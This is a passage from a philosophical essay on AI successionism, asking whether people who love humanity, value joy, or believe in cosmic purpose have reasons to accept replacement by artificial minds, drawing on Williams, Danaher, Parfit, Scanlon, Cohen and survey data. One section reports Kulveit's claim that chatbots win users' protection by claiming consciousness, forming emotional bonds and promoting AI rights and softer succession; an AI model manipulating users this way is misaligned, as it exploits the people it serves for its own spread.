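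Kagan also argues against Singer's principle that we should give equal consideration to like interests. Jaquet presents the argument as a dilemma. If "like" interests are those that matter equally to their holders' well-being, the principle conflicts with common beliefs, such as the belief that an innocent prisoner's misery counts for more than a guilty one's. If they are interests alike in every morally relevant way, Singer has to assume that species is not relevant, which is what he wanted to show. Jaquet thinks both objections succeed. He proposes instead that speciesism is wrong because species, like skin colour, is a *merely* biological property, which implies nothing about anyone's mind. This would be a good reply to someone who thought that human DNA made a creature's pain worse, but it is less effective against the woman, because she loves people she has lived among and her attachment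 to them doesn't depend on a belief about DNA.

Kagan's own view helps her less than his defence of speciesists suggests. He thinks hardly anyone really is a speciesist. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering* reports his point that nobody thinks Superman matters less because he belongs to another species. Kagan suggests that most of us give extra weight to persons and to those who *could have been* persons, such as people with severe brain damage. McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, finds it arbitrary to include people who have lost the chance to become persons but leave out infants, who still have it. If we include everyone who could become a person, a dog might qualify once scientists knew how to make its brain grow. McMahan still suspects that speciesism is a mere prejudice.

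If Kagan is right, conscious and rational machines would have the same moral status as we do. But Superman is one immigrant, brought up by human parents, and he isn't asking anyone to make way for him. A person could think that Superman matters as much as his human neighbours do and still resist if the rest of Krypton wanted to take over the Earth.

### Aliens that people build

Williams was writing about visitors from space. The comparison with AI is an inference, and his cases fit it only in part.

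The resisters in Williams's story did not invite the aliens, whereas people who build AI systems decide whether there will be another side at all. Until artificial persons exist, someone who favours replacement is proposing to create them and then let them replace us, not joining them against us. Asking which side we are on makes more sense once they exist, because someone might then lose something if we refuse to make way.

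AI systems also learn from human writing. Aliens and humans might struggle to find shared arguments, but an AI system can use nearly all of ours. It can even produce an appeal to loyalty to its own kind, though it need not feel that loyalty. This ability to argue undermines one of Williams's contrasts between speciesism and racism. He says that the only moral question about other animals is how *we* should treat *them*, because they can't answer back, whereas a white man who thinks this about black people is already prejudiced. If some AI systems came to have interests and could argue for them, a person who thought that the only question was how to treat them might be prejudiced in the same way.

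On the other hand, an AI's judgement that humanity should no longer exist would be weaker evidence than the aliens' judgement. The aliens form their own opinion of us, whereas an AI might only be repeating the contempt that people have expressed for one another in its training texts. Williams warns that trying to justify every aspect of humanity before "a higher court" leads to self-deception or self-hatred. If we treated such an AI as that court, it would be judging us by opinions it learned from us.

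AI systems might not always have to remain outsiders. Savulescu argues that species is an arbitrary category because it depends on things like chromosomes and the ability to interbreed. He imagines discovering that half of the people around us are made of silicon, and thinks we would not mind very much. Grau agrees, but concludes that our ordinary idea of a human being is not a biological one, since we would still regard our silicon neighbours as human.

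This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, but it makes the boundary of "us" less certain. The silicon neighbours in Savulescu's example have gone to school with us and come to our funerals, unlike a system that has only read about such things. The AI researcher who told Vox that the human spirit would live on in machines trained on human text was treating the reading as enough. A machine that had grown up in a family would be a harder case, and so might the machines that grew up with its children.

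### Whose loyalty would survive

Some people would lose their loyalty to humanity if their false beliefs were corrected. A man may want humanity to continue because he thinks the universe exists for our sake. If he is wrong, he has lost his ground for wanting it, though he may find another. Other people value humanity because they think only human beings can be conscious, love anyone, or write music worth hearing. If machines could do these things, those people would discover that they had cared about consciousness or music more than about human beings. Someone who opposes replacement only because she expects it to be violent would have no objection to a gentle one.

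People can also be wrong about what human beings are like. Someone who loves an idealised humanity may stop loving it after reading enough history. But family members often know one another's faults well and love one another anyway, and Williams thought there were "many things to loathe about human beings" and was still not ashamed of his loyalty to them.

Loyalty also does not require believing that its object is the best available. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose work Pugh and colleagues discuss, defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. A family may keep a rickety dining table because a grandfather built it, although they know that a new one would be sturdier. Cohen's critics suspect that his view is only a bias toward whatever already exists, and some people may find on reflection that their own attachment is only that. If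 the family would be just as content a month after losing the table, they were probably attached to their routine rather than to the table.

The woman can accept that the universe is indifferent to us and that the advocate is right about how good artificial lives could be. Her love would survive both beliefs, because neither contradicts anything it depends on. Many other people could not confidently say whether they are like her, because they have never met a nonhuman person.

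## Can people who care about humanity reach acceptance by reasoning?

Suppose the woman who loves humanity is called Ana. She loves her family, is loyal to the human species, and hates suffering wherever it occurs. Ben values joy, knowledge and consciousness, no matter who has them. Chloe values humanity because she believes the universe has a purpose for it. If all three thought hard about Shiller's argument, would they find reasons to accept replacement?

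We have to apply Williams's thesis to these three people ourselves. To keep the focus on what they care about, we can suppose Shiller is right that artificial minds can be conscious, that their lives would go better than ours, and that humanity could die out gently. Williams's official formula can only rule reasons out, so we also have to assume, as he seems to have believed, that a desire gives a person some reason if it survives sound deliberation.

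Accepting replacement can mean judging that it would be better, taking consolation in it, not resisting it, or helping to bring it about. Ana, Ben and Chloe do not differ over the first. Judging is a matter of belief, and Williams agrees that what one person should believe on given evidence is what anyone should. If Shiller is right about the facts, all three have decisive reason to judge that lives would go better after replacement. Their reasons for the rest depend on what they want:

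| | Ana | Ben | Chloe, if the universe has no purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking consolation | Some reason | Decisive reason | No reason |
| Not resisting | Some reason, decisive if resistance is hopeless | Decisive reason | No reason |
| Helping | Some reason, not decisive | Some reason, decisive if he has no competing loyalties | No reason |

### Ben and the value of joy

Ben can reach acceptance most directly, because his S contains a disposition to welcome joy, knowledge and consciousness in anyone. If artificial minds would have more of all three, giving them the land and energy that human beings now use would produce more of what he values. He can reach this conclusion without believing anything false.

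He does have to work out what he means by valuing joy. He might want whoever exists to be joyful, or he might want there to be more joyful beings, and only the second gives him a reason to create joyful beings. Many people may not want the second. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7, close to the midpoint.

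If Ben does want more joyful beings, he has decisive reason not to resist a gentle replacement, since nobody he knows would suffer from it. But he may have only a weak reason to want humanity to end. If artificial minds could live on other planets, the Earth would be a tiny part of what was available to them, so Ben could have almost everything he wanted while human beings stayed where they were. He would object to their keeping the Earth only if he were a very strict maximiser.

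His reasoning also depends on the facts we granted Shiller. If the successors were not conscious, Ben would be like the man who mixes petrol with tonic. He would have tried to get what he wanted and got something else, and nobody would be left to notice the mistake. He can't yet rule this out, so he has a strong reason to wait until people understand consciousness much better.

### Chloe and the purpose of the universe

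Chloe's love of humanity depends on her belief that the universe has a purpose for us, which may be false. If it is false, her love gives her no reason to refuse replacement, but it doesn't follow that she has a reason to accept it. Similarly, a man who learns that his glass contains petrol loses his reason to drink from it but doesn't gain a reason to drink something else. An advocate who talks Chloe out of her belief would still have to find another motive in her S that favours replacement.

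He could tell her that the universe's real purpose is to produce artificial minds. This could well persuade her, because she is already disposed to serve a cosmic purpose. But the route would not be sound, because he would be replacing one false belief with another. Verdon's faith in the universe's drive toward intelligence has the same weakness as Chloe's faith in humanity.

Chloe may also be right. Many religious people believe that God has a purpose for humanity, and if they are right, sound deliberation won't change their loyalty. Whether such a person has a reason to refuse replacement could then depend on whether God exists.

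It can also be hard to tell whether someone's love depends on a belief or only began with it. A man may befriend a colleague because he wrongly thinks they went to the same school, and stay friends with him after learning that they didn't. Chloe could find that she loves human beings whatever the universe intends, which would make her more like Ana.

Psychologists have found people of both kinds. In the experiments in *Humans first*, many participants thought that every individual, human or not, should give priority to its own species, a view Ana could share. Some instead tended to see humans as superior in an absolute sense, which is closer to Chloe's view.

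### What Ana's compassion asks for

Ana's compassion counts in favour of replacement. Human beings suffer, and their descendants will too. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, suggests that artificial beings might not have to suffer. Pain warns us of danger, but a designed being could have a warning system that doesn't hurt. If Ana only had to decide what sort of beings the next generation would contain, her compassion would lead her to favour the artificial ones. She would not be relying on a false belief, so she has some reason to accept replacement.

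However, an empty planet would satisfy her hatred of suffering just as well. Her compassion gives her reasons to spare future people pain and to be kind to any artificial beings who exist, but no reason to create happy ones.

Ana can also serve her compassion in other ways. Better medicine and kinder laws would reduce suffering while humanity continued, whereas nothing can serve her loyalty to humanity if humanity ends. Williams thinks people who deliberate well look for ways to satisfy several motives together. For Ana, that means keeping humanity going and making human life less painful. She has to decide whether compassion or loyalty matters more only if she can't satisfy both.

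Some situations would force Ana to decide. Suppose human beings could keep their way of life only by tormenting conscious machines. Her compassion might then outweigh her attachment to that way of life, though she would surely try giving up the machines before giving up humanity. Or suppose that replacement were certain and that fighting it would only bring hunger and riots. Her compassion and her love for her family would each give her reason to stop fighting, and together these reasons could be decisive, but they would give her no reason to help with the replacement.

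### What people mind about extinction

Ana may not know how she would feel about any of this until she pictures it properly. Schubert, Caviola and Faber's main experiments show how much a few sentences of prompting can change people's answers. The experiments adapt a thought experiment of Parfit's that compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone.

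Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best, 80 per cent of people dying as second and everyone dying as worst. The experimenters then asked these participants which difference was greater, the one between the first two outcomes or the one between the last two. People who mainly mind the deaths should choose the first difference, because it involves four times as many deaths. People who mainly mind losing humanity's future should choose the second, because humanity could recover if 20 per cent survived. Parfit expected most people to choose the first difference, but he thought the second was greater.

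Schubert and colleagues randomly gave 1,251 British participants one of five versions of the question, and then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table gives the percentage who thought the second difference was greater.

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras, not humans | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile and kills nobody | 47% | 29% |
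| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about most people's first reaction. But when the experimenters reminded people of the future, many more thought losing it was the worst part of extinction. People who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were also more likely to think so. This is some evidence that reflection makes extinction seem worse, though people who are good at such tests may also differ in many other ways.

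The sterility version is closest to Shiller's gentle extinction. Among the British participants, removing the deaths made the loss of the future stand out. In the American sample, this effect was too small to rule out chance.

A successionist could find some encouragement in the last row. If people mind extinction because it would prevent a long and happy future, perhaps artificial minds could have that future instead. But the experiment described a happy human future, and participants also read that extinction would mean the loss of all human knowledge and culture. Artificial minds could make up for the lost happiness and culture but not for the lost human beings, and participants may have differed in which of these losses they minded.

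### Picturing the successors

Stories can push people's feelings about replacement in either direction. Danaher begins with an episode of *Star Trek* in which Data, an android, builds a daughter named Lal. Scientists try to take her away to study her, and she dies from a design fault, though Data saves her memories in his own brain. Viewers can easily feel for both of them, and someone who had never cared about artificial beings might start to. But human actors play Data and Lal, so viewers may be responding to a human father and daughter. If Ana came to welcome successors because she pictured them with human faces, and they turned out to be nothing like that, her new motive would depend on a false belief.

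It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and imagine every artificial mind as a cold killer, which is not a fair way to consider the idea either.

Danaher also mentions *The Children of Men*, a novel and film set in a world where nobody can have children. The infertility kills no one, but people despair. A reader who thought gentle extinction would be painless might come to doubt that people could live through it as calmly as Shiller hopes. Shiller could answer that people in the story have no successors to comfort them. Whether successors would comfort Ana depends on what she hopes the future will hold.

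### Could artificial offspring carry on Ana's projects?

Danaher offers the most developed route from ordinary hopes to creating artificial beings. He puts it in five steps, which go roughly like this:

1. Our lives get much of their meaning from the lives that will continue after we die.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that make it more likely that what gives our lives meaning will last.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make it more likely that such lives will continue.
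4. Creating artificial offspring is more likely to achieve this than having biological offspring.
5. So we have reason to pursue the creation of artificial offspring.

Step 1 comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who calls those later lives the "collective afterlife". He defended the idea in a 2013 book with two thought experiments. In the first, you know that you will live a long, normal life, but that a disaster such as an asteroid strike will destroy all human life thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks much of what you do would then lose its point. A cancer researcher, for example, might wonder why they should look for a cure if nobody will be left to need it.

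Perhaps you would only be grieving for your children and friends, who would die in the disaster. Scheffler's second case rules out this explanation because nobody dies early. Everyone becomes infertile, so the people now alive are the last. Scheffler thinks we would still despair, and concludes that we care whether strangers live after us.

This suits an internalist, because it starts from things most people already want. Danaher says his argument concerns the meaning of *our* lives, not the good of the offspring. If Ana's work matters to her partly because other people will take it up, she has a motive from which to deliberate.

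Danaher supports step 4 by describing what artificial offspring would be like. They would share our outlook and care about similar things, but would be less prone to disease, distraction and weakness of will. They would not need air or water and could live long enough to travel to other stars, so they could carry on our projects after the Sun had destroyed the Earth. They would also spare women the burdens of pregnancy.

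He expects some readers to say that only human successors will do. He replies that the loss of our own genetic line cannot be what upsets us about universal infertility, since we also despair about strangers, and he concludes that what we want from future generations is a way of life like ours. But all the strangers in Scheffler's example are human, so although Ana's reaction shows that her hopes extend beyond her family, it doesn't show that they extend beyond her species.

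Danaher then repeats the asteroid case with artificial offspring. Suppose the next generation will consist entirely of beings like Data, and a catastrophe will destroy them thirty days after your death. He thinks we would feel much the same despair. Perhaps we would, but this does not show that artificial offspring could take the place of human ones. I might be heartbroken to lose either of two friends, though neither could replace the other. A better test would be to tell the last human generation that artificial offspring will follow them, and ask how much of their despair goes away.

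For Ana, the answer would probably vary by project. If she were writing a history of her town, artificial readers might enjoy it. If she were looking for a cure for cancer, it would be as useless to them as it would be on an empty planet, because Danaher designs them not to get ill. They could remember the people she loves and speak those people's languages, but she wanted human beings to do these things.

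Scheffler thinks many of our values depend on our vulnerability, and so might mean little to beings who were not vulnerable. Danaher answers that artificial offspring could still have accidents, suffer attacks or run out of power. These dangers would give them something to fear, but a being who has never been ill or grown old might still find much of human literature puzzling.

Danaher also argues for less than a successionist needs. He says explicitly that he is not proposing to stop people having biological children, and that biological and artificial offspring could coexist. If Ana wants somebody to carry on her work, having both kinds of offspring improves her chances, so she has some reason to help create artificial ones. But this is a reason to add to humanity, not to replace it. If humanity were dying out anyway, the same reason would be much stronger, and she could take real consolation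 in knowing that somebody would read her book.

Danaher's argument gives her less reason to welcome the successors Faggella imagines. Danaher thinks it very important that artificial offspring not be drastically different from us, because they might otherwise stop caring about our projects. A mind whose joys and values we could not imagine might have no interest in the history of a small town.

Many people would not get as far as Ana. In a May and June poll by YouGov (2026), 83 per cent of Americans agreed with a statement from the pope's encyclical that AI cannot know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. Anyone who believes this of all future AI must think that artificial offspring would lack the outlook that Danaher says they need. If that belief is mistaken, correcting it might allow people who hold it to reach acceptance by his route.

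### Preferring one's own kind

Nina Panickssery would stop at about the same point as Ana. She compares her loyalty to humanity with her preference for her own family. She says she would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she thinks successionists ignore this preference. But if extinction were almost inevitable, she would think it worth trying to build a worthy successor.

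She could accept humanity changing very gradually if each generation came from the one before and had its approval, as in our own evolution from apes. She contrasts this with a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. This might be an excellent result on an impartial view, but the chimpanzees seem to have been given no reason to look forward to it.

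Panickssery describes her preference as built into her by biology. A successionist can reply that biology also gives people an urge to hurt their rivals, and that decent people restrain it. We have to ask which of our natural desires we endorse. Williams could agree, since not every desire survives deliberation. But people restrain the urge to hurt because it conflicts with much else they care about. Ana's preference for human beings conflicts with much less. It might sometimes compete with her compassion, but it also supports her love of her family, her work and her language.

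A successionist could also say that Ana loves people for qualities such as humour and kindness, and that she might love artificial beings even more if she met some who had more of these qualities. This is an optimistic internal reason statement, and it may be true, since people often come to love someone they expected to dislike. But parents who love a second child don't conclude that the first can be replaced. If Ana came to love artificial beings, she would have a strong reason to look after them, and she would want them to live alongside her grandchildren.

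### Conviction without deliberation

People can also become convinced that replacement is good without finding any sound route to it. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit explains how this could happen, especially among people who build AI. They want to think of themselves as good, but most of them know the arguments that their work is dangerous. They are sad at the thought of humans becoming obsolete and afraid of extinction. They would also like to be on the winning side of history, and they are used to technology making life better. Believing in a worthy successor resolves these tensions, because it lets them think that the future will be good and that they are heroes for building it. Kulveit thinks beliefs with this effect tend to spread whether or not they are true.

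An engineer who wants to be good does not fulfill that wish by believing in successors, because the belief only makes her feel good. She would not be getting what she wanted if the successors would be unconscious, or if nobody had the right to build them. She might object that she has deliberated from her S because it includes this wish, but the comfort she takes in the belief is not evidence that it is true.

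Kulveit advises people to be suspicious of any surprisingly elegant answer that makes them the hero. The engineer could ask herself whether she would still find the case for replacement convincing if she worked in a hospital. If she would not, her conviction probably rests partly on her job, when it should rest on the argument.

One commenter on the essay objected that somebody could write much the same thing about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about belief in AI doom. The objection is good, because people who defend humanity get to be heroes too. Ana should ask whether she would still want human beings to continue if nobody admired her for saying so. If she would, her loyalty doesn't depend on admiration. Either way, an explanation of why people hold a view can only give them a reason to recheck their reasoning, and doesn't show whether that reasoning is sound.

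AI systems may make this checking harder. Kulveit points out that chatbots can gain people's protection, and so spread, by claiming to be conscious or forming bonds with their users. He expects them to promote softer versions of succession, such as a partnership between humans and AI. He says some ChatGPT personas already persuade people to depend on them emotionally and to advocate AI rights. He also warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy.

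### What surveys say about people's motives

Most people say that human extinction would be bad, but a sizeable minority do not. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys that asked people in the United States and China about extinction within the next hundred years. Across the surveys, 66 to 70 per cent thought it would be bad, 6 to 9 per cent thought it would be good, and the rest thought it would be neither. The samples were small, at 143 to 251 people each, but the results were very similar in the two countries.

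The Americans' reasons are more useful for our question. The ones they most strongly endorsed were that extinction would destroy all human progress, break our duty to protect future generations, and cause pain to the people who died. An advocate of gentle replacement could reply that artificial minds could preserve what humanity has learned and that nobody would have to die in pain, and Shiller would count artificial beings among the future generations. These replies might persuade some people who now think that extinction would be terrible. But participants on average still thought extinction bad when it involved no suffering. Most had also been imagining a catastrophe, so we can't tell from their answers what they would think of a slow decline with successors.

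People are also wary of the technology that might produce successors. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults, of whom 66 per cent called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI and 23 per cent called it a bad reason. Among those who knew most about what AI can already do, 79 per cent called it a good reason. Some of the 23 per cent may have thought extinction too unlikely to worry about, so their answer doesn't imply that more than a very few welcomed it.

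No one seems to have surveyed people on whether they would accept the end of humanity if artificial minds with better lives took its place, so we can't say how many people are like Ana and how many are like Ben.

Some evidence suggests that a little instruction in reasoning would not change people's priorities. Coleman and colleagues gave some of their American participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which means multiplying how likely an outcome is by how good or bad it would be. Most of them learned the method well enough to answer practice questions. Participants then said how they would divide resources between preventing extinction and present concerns such as healthcare and education. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average was −0.69 for those who had taken the training and −0.68 for those who had not. Perhaps their priorities were fixed, or perhaps they had already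 been reasoning in roughly this way. The training may also have been too short to make a difference.

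## If external reasons exist, do they favour replacement?

If Williams was wrong, Ana can have a reason to accept replacement even though nothing she cares about would lead her to it. But she may still have no such reason, because externalists agree only that some reasons are external, not on which ones. A utilitarian externalist may think she has decisive reason to help bring about the best world, while another externalist may think her ties to other human beings give her reasons to refuse.

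Ben could even have an external reason to refuse. He feels no attachment to his species, and on Williams's view nobody can insist that he has a reason to protect it. But many externalists think a father has a reason to look after his child even if he doesn't care about her. If being human is at all like being a father, Ben has a reason to protect humanity that he fails to see.

### Is humanity a close tie?

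Parfit thought that external reasons can be partial as well as impartial. When one act would be impartially best and another would be better for ourselves or people close to us, he thought we often have sufficient reason to do either. Suppose I could save either a distant stranger's life or myself from an injury. Parfit thought I could rationally do either, whether I stood to lose one finger or both legs. If I faced only a small flesh wound, he thought I should save the stranger, but there is no exact severity of injury at which this changes. He thought we can compare partial and impartial reasons, but only imprecisely.

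Ana might therefore have sufficient reason to refuse replacement even if it would make the world better. But Parfit also thought that impartial reasons decisively outweigh many self-interested ones, and an advocate of replacement could say that billions of wonderful artificial lives matter far more than one stranger's life. Ana could answer that the stranger will die without help, whereas artificial beings who never exist will not be harmed.

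She also has to show that humanity counts as a close tie. Parfit had in mind relatives and people we love, but Ana has never met most human beings. Scheffler's argument in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* would help her. He accepts that people are terrified of dying, but he thinks the imminent disappearance of the human race would do far more than our own deaths to stop other things from mattering to us. If he is right, people may depend on humanity's survival more than they realise.

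A further difficulty is that Parfit's view concerns what would be better *for* someone, and it is not obvious for whom gentle extinction would be worse. Descendants whom Ana never has will not miss anything. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit imagines that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years by a method that leaves them unable to have children, so human history ends when they die. He asks whether this would be bad, even though they all had the long lives they chose.

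Ana could say that the last generations would be worse off, if Scheffler is right that they would despair. Some of them might be her grandchildren, to whom she would certainly have close ties. Or she could say that she has a tie to humanity itself, as a patriot may love a country and not only its citizens. Parfit's view would have to be broadened to cover this second kind of tie.

Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial, and will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons will probably come to favour our extinction, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two. If he is right, the case for continuing depends heavily on whether those generations still have such attachments.

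### Parfit on our successors

Parfit had high hopes for whoever comes after us. In *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote that we live during "the hinge of history" and will soon have greater powers to transform "ourselves and our successors". At the end of the third volume, Parfit (2017) wrote that "future humans, or supra-humans" may achieve great goods that we cannot now imagine. If we are the only rational beings in the universe, he added, it matters even more whether we have "descendants or successors".

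Parfit's supra-humans could be our own descendants after they have changed themselves, so the word "or" need not mean that he did not mind which, as an advocate of replacement might think. He does not mention machines in either passage or propose that human beings be replaced, and in the earlier one he hoped that *humanity* would survive its most dangerous period.

He also thought that some of our successors might live lives that would give all of us, including those who suffered most, reasons to be glad that the universe exists. This could console Ana if humanity were ending anyway, but it gives her no reason to end humanity.

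### What no one could reasonably reject

According to Scanlon's contractualism, morality concerns what we can justify to one another, and an act is wrong if it violates a principle that no one could reasonably reject. In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit identifies two restrictions on objections to a principle. People may not appeal to how good or bad the outcome would be impersonally, and they may object only on behalf of single individuals, so small complaints cannot add up to a large one. In Scanlon's example, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and will be in severe pain for an hour unless the station interrupts a football match. No viewer has a complaint as serious as Jones's, however many are enjoying the match.

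On Scanlon's test, we would apparently do nothing wrong by declining to create artificial successors. These beings could not reject a principle that allows us to leave them uncreated, because if we follow it they will never exist, and Parfit agrees that we cannot appeal to the objections of merely possible people. An advocate could not reject it by pointing to the well-being the universe would lack, because that is an impersonal complaint.

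But the test may not condemn a gentle extinction either. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four objections to extinction:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- Rational life and civilisation would be lost.
- Existing people would suffer pain or death.
- People would suffer various psychological traumas.

She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. A violent replacement would therefore be wrong, and so might one that left the last generations in despair. If everyone freely chose to have no children and was content with the choice, nobody would have a complaint. But Ana would not be content, and her grief would count against a plan to end humanity. Until artificial beings exist, they have no complaints to weigh against hers.

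Once such beings exist, they will have complaints too. If a million of them would each gain a little from Ana's land, their complaints could not be added together to outweigh hers, just as the football viewers' complaints could not be added together to outweigh Jones's. But one being who could enjoy a thousand times as much as any human might have a very serious complaint. Scanlon could answer that Ana would be much worse off than that being, and that people have stronger claims the worse off they are, a principle that Parfit urges him to give more weight.

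Parfit wants Scanlon to drop both restrictions, partly because of the non-identity problem. An energy policy that greatly lowers the quality of life a century from now may not be worse for anyone alive then. Parfit thinks we could still reject a principle permitting the policy, because the policy would make things go much worse.

Parfit also describes doctors whose patients will all die at 30 without treatment. The doctors could give one patient, Jack, another forty years, or give Jack and a million others another five years each. Scanlon's restriction to single individuals implies that they should give Jack the forty years. Parfit finds this clearly false.

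Parfit's objections are persuasive, but dropping the restrictions would help an advocate of replacement. The advocate could then reject a principle that let humanity keep the Earth, on the ground that the outcome would be much worse, and could count all the artificial lives that would be better than ours. This would not settle the matter, because Ana could still raise her own objections.

Even if Scanlon keeps the restrictions, he could say that the happiness of artificial beings gives us some reason to create them, though we would wrong nobody by deciding not to. His test covers only what we owe to one another, and he thinks we also have impersonal reasons, such as reasons to relieve the pain of animals.

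### Valuing something without wanting more of it

Scanlon also argues that valuing something does not always mean producing as much of it as possible. People who value friendship are loyal to their friends. Someone who betrayed a friend to make three new ones would not be showing that he valued friendship. Similarly, someone who values rational, conscious beings might think we should mainly respect and protect the ones that already exist.

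Johann Frick uses a similar idea to explain why humanity should survive. He thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake because of its capacities for complex language, moral thought, art and science, and its sense of history. On his view, we should respond by cherishing and protecting humanity, which need not mean creating as many people as we can. This would explain why it matters that humanity lasts. If only the number of happy lives mattered, trillions of people living at once, followed by extinction, would be just as good as the same number spread over millions of years.

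In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns objects that Frick needs to say what "humanity" means. We can protect the Great Sphinx of Giza without building more sphinxes, but human beings die, so humanity will end if we create no new ones. She compares humanity to a forest. Keeping a forest doesn't require planting other forests, but it does require replacing its trees.

She doubts that humanity is simply the collection of living human beings. If a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason, our species would survive, but she suspects that many people would say humanity had not. This suggests that humanity consists at least partly in what human beings can do. But she points out that if humanity is only a set of abilities and achievements, it could continue without any humans.

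Frick imagines generations of human beings who know nothing about the people before them, and thinks that much of what we mean by humanity would be lost. Artificial minds that had learned from our books would know far more about our history than those people did. An advocate of replacement could therefore say that artificial minds would carry humanity on, as a forest continues when faster-growing trees replace the old ones.

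Lavazza and Vilaça report Murphy's related objection to the idea that we should perpetuate humanity because human life brings such great benefits. If later beings could have greater benefits by moving away from human nature, the same idea could justify ending human life as we know it. Any defence of humanity that appeals only to its good qualities faces this objection, because other beings could have better ones.

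### Keeping what is already here

G. A. Cohen's bias in favour of existing value, which he calls conservatism, avoids this problem, because a better rival does not remove the reason to keep what we have. Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) gives three grounds for the bias, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* explains:

- **Personal value.** A thing may matter because of its relationship to someone, as the grandfather's table does to his family.
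- **Particular value.** A thing may be worth keeping as the particular valuable thing it is, and not merely for the amount of value in it.
- **Acceptance.** We should take some things as they come, without treating everything as material to shape.

Personal value gives Ana a reason to keep humanity but may not give Ben one, whereas particular value could give both of them a reason. Even if artificial minds had every capacity that makes humanity valuable, they would not be this particular humanity. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* cites Cohen and Frick for the view that it is appropriate to value humanity itself in this conservative way. But this bias is not absolute, so a large enough gain could still justify replacement.

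Philosophers also disagree about where conservative reasons come from. Nebel, in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three views. Cohen holds that we should respect existing things that are valuable in themselves. Scheffler holds that valuing something already involves being disposed to preserve it. Nebel thinks both views have problems, and derives conservative reasons from our concern for the good of things that can fare well or badly. His view easily supports protecting people, but it is less clear that a species has a good of its own. When we say that a language is thriving, we may mean only that many people speak it. If humanity is like a language in this respect, Nebel's view gives us strong reasons to protect living people but perhaps none to prevent a gentle extinction.

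A consequentialist may not need conservatism to explain Cohen's examples. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that historical significance can be part of a thing's value. A sturdier new table would still lack the history of the grandfather's. This would also give humanity some protection from replacement, though enough happiness among its successors might outweigh its history. Sass adds that we may still feel a stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than to promote them.

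In a lecture, *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations* (2015), Scheffler asks whether this kind of conservatism involves an irrational bias about time. If artificial minds had been here first, Cohen's principle would have given them a reason not to let us replace them, however valuable we were. This does not seem irrational, since beings who already exist have something to lose. But once conscious machines exist, the same principle will give Ana a reason to preserve them too.

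### Killing people to make room

An individual is *replaceable* if we can make up for killing it painlessly by creating another whose life will contain at least as much good as the first would have had left. Peter Singer argued that animals without self-awareness are replaceable but persons are not. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, agrees with much of this but rejects Singer's main argument about persons.

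Singer compared a new desire to a debt. Satisfying the desire cancels the debt but leaves nobody better off than if the desire had never existed, which is why we don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. Fulfilling the desires of newly created people therefore could not make up for frustrating someone's desire to go on living. If this were right, the satisfied desires of artificial beings would add nothing to the case for creating them, though Singer could still count their happiness. McMahan objects that if desires were always debts, satisfying them could only stop a life from being bad and never make it good.

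His own argument is that people's interest in staying alive gives us a much stronger reason to save them than the impersonal reason we have to create someone who would enjoy the same benefits. Suppose we can either save a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, or create a person who will live to 60. Either choice gives someone sixty years of life, but it is hard to believe we have equally strong reasons for both.

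A strong reason can still lose to enough weaker ones, so creating a very large number of happy new people might seem to justify killing one person. To avoid this conclusion, McMahan adds a moral constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to it. He thinks the constraint isn't absolute but still ensures that persons are never replaceable in practice.

This is a good argument against any replacement that kills people, but it does not apply to the gentle extinction that Shiller proposes. McMahan also believes that we have a moral reason to create people who would be well off, which Shiller could use to support his view.

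### Giving everything to AI

Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that turned resources into well-being so efficiently that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone else to it. He meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, but Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have argued that digital minds could be utility monsters. They might be cheap to produce and might experience hundreds of years of life in a short time.

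Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, thinks it would be wrong to sacrifice humanity to such minds, but shows that this is hard to explain if we accept both *welfarism* and *consequentialism*. Welfarism is the view that only well-being makes an outcome good, and consequentialism is the view that what we ought to do depends only on how good the consequences are.

Suppose the resources needed for one happy human could support ten artificial minds, each with 100 times as much well-being. Hong's argument then goes as follows.

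1. Replacing one happy human with ten such minds always makes the world better.
2. We could start with a world of 100 humans and make this replacement again and again, until only artificial minds were left. Each world would be better than the one before.
3. If one world is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.
4. So the world with no humans is the best of them all.

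Most welfarist theories imply step 1, because each replacement raises both total and average well-being. *Prioritarians* give extra weight to people who are badly off, for example by adding up the square roots of everyone's well-being. Each replacement would then multiply the human's contribution by 100 instead of 1,000, which is still a huge improvement.

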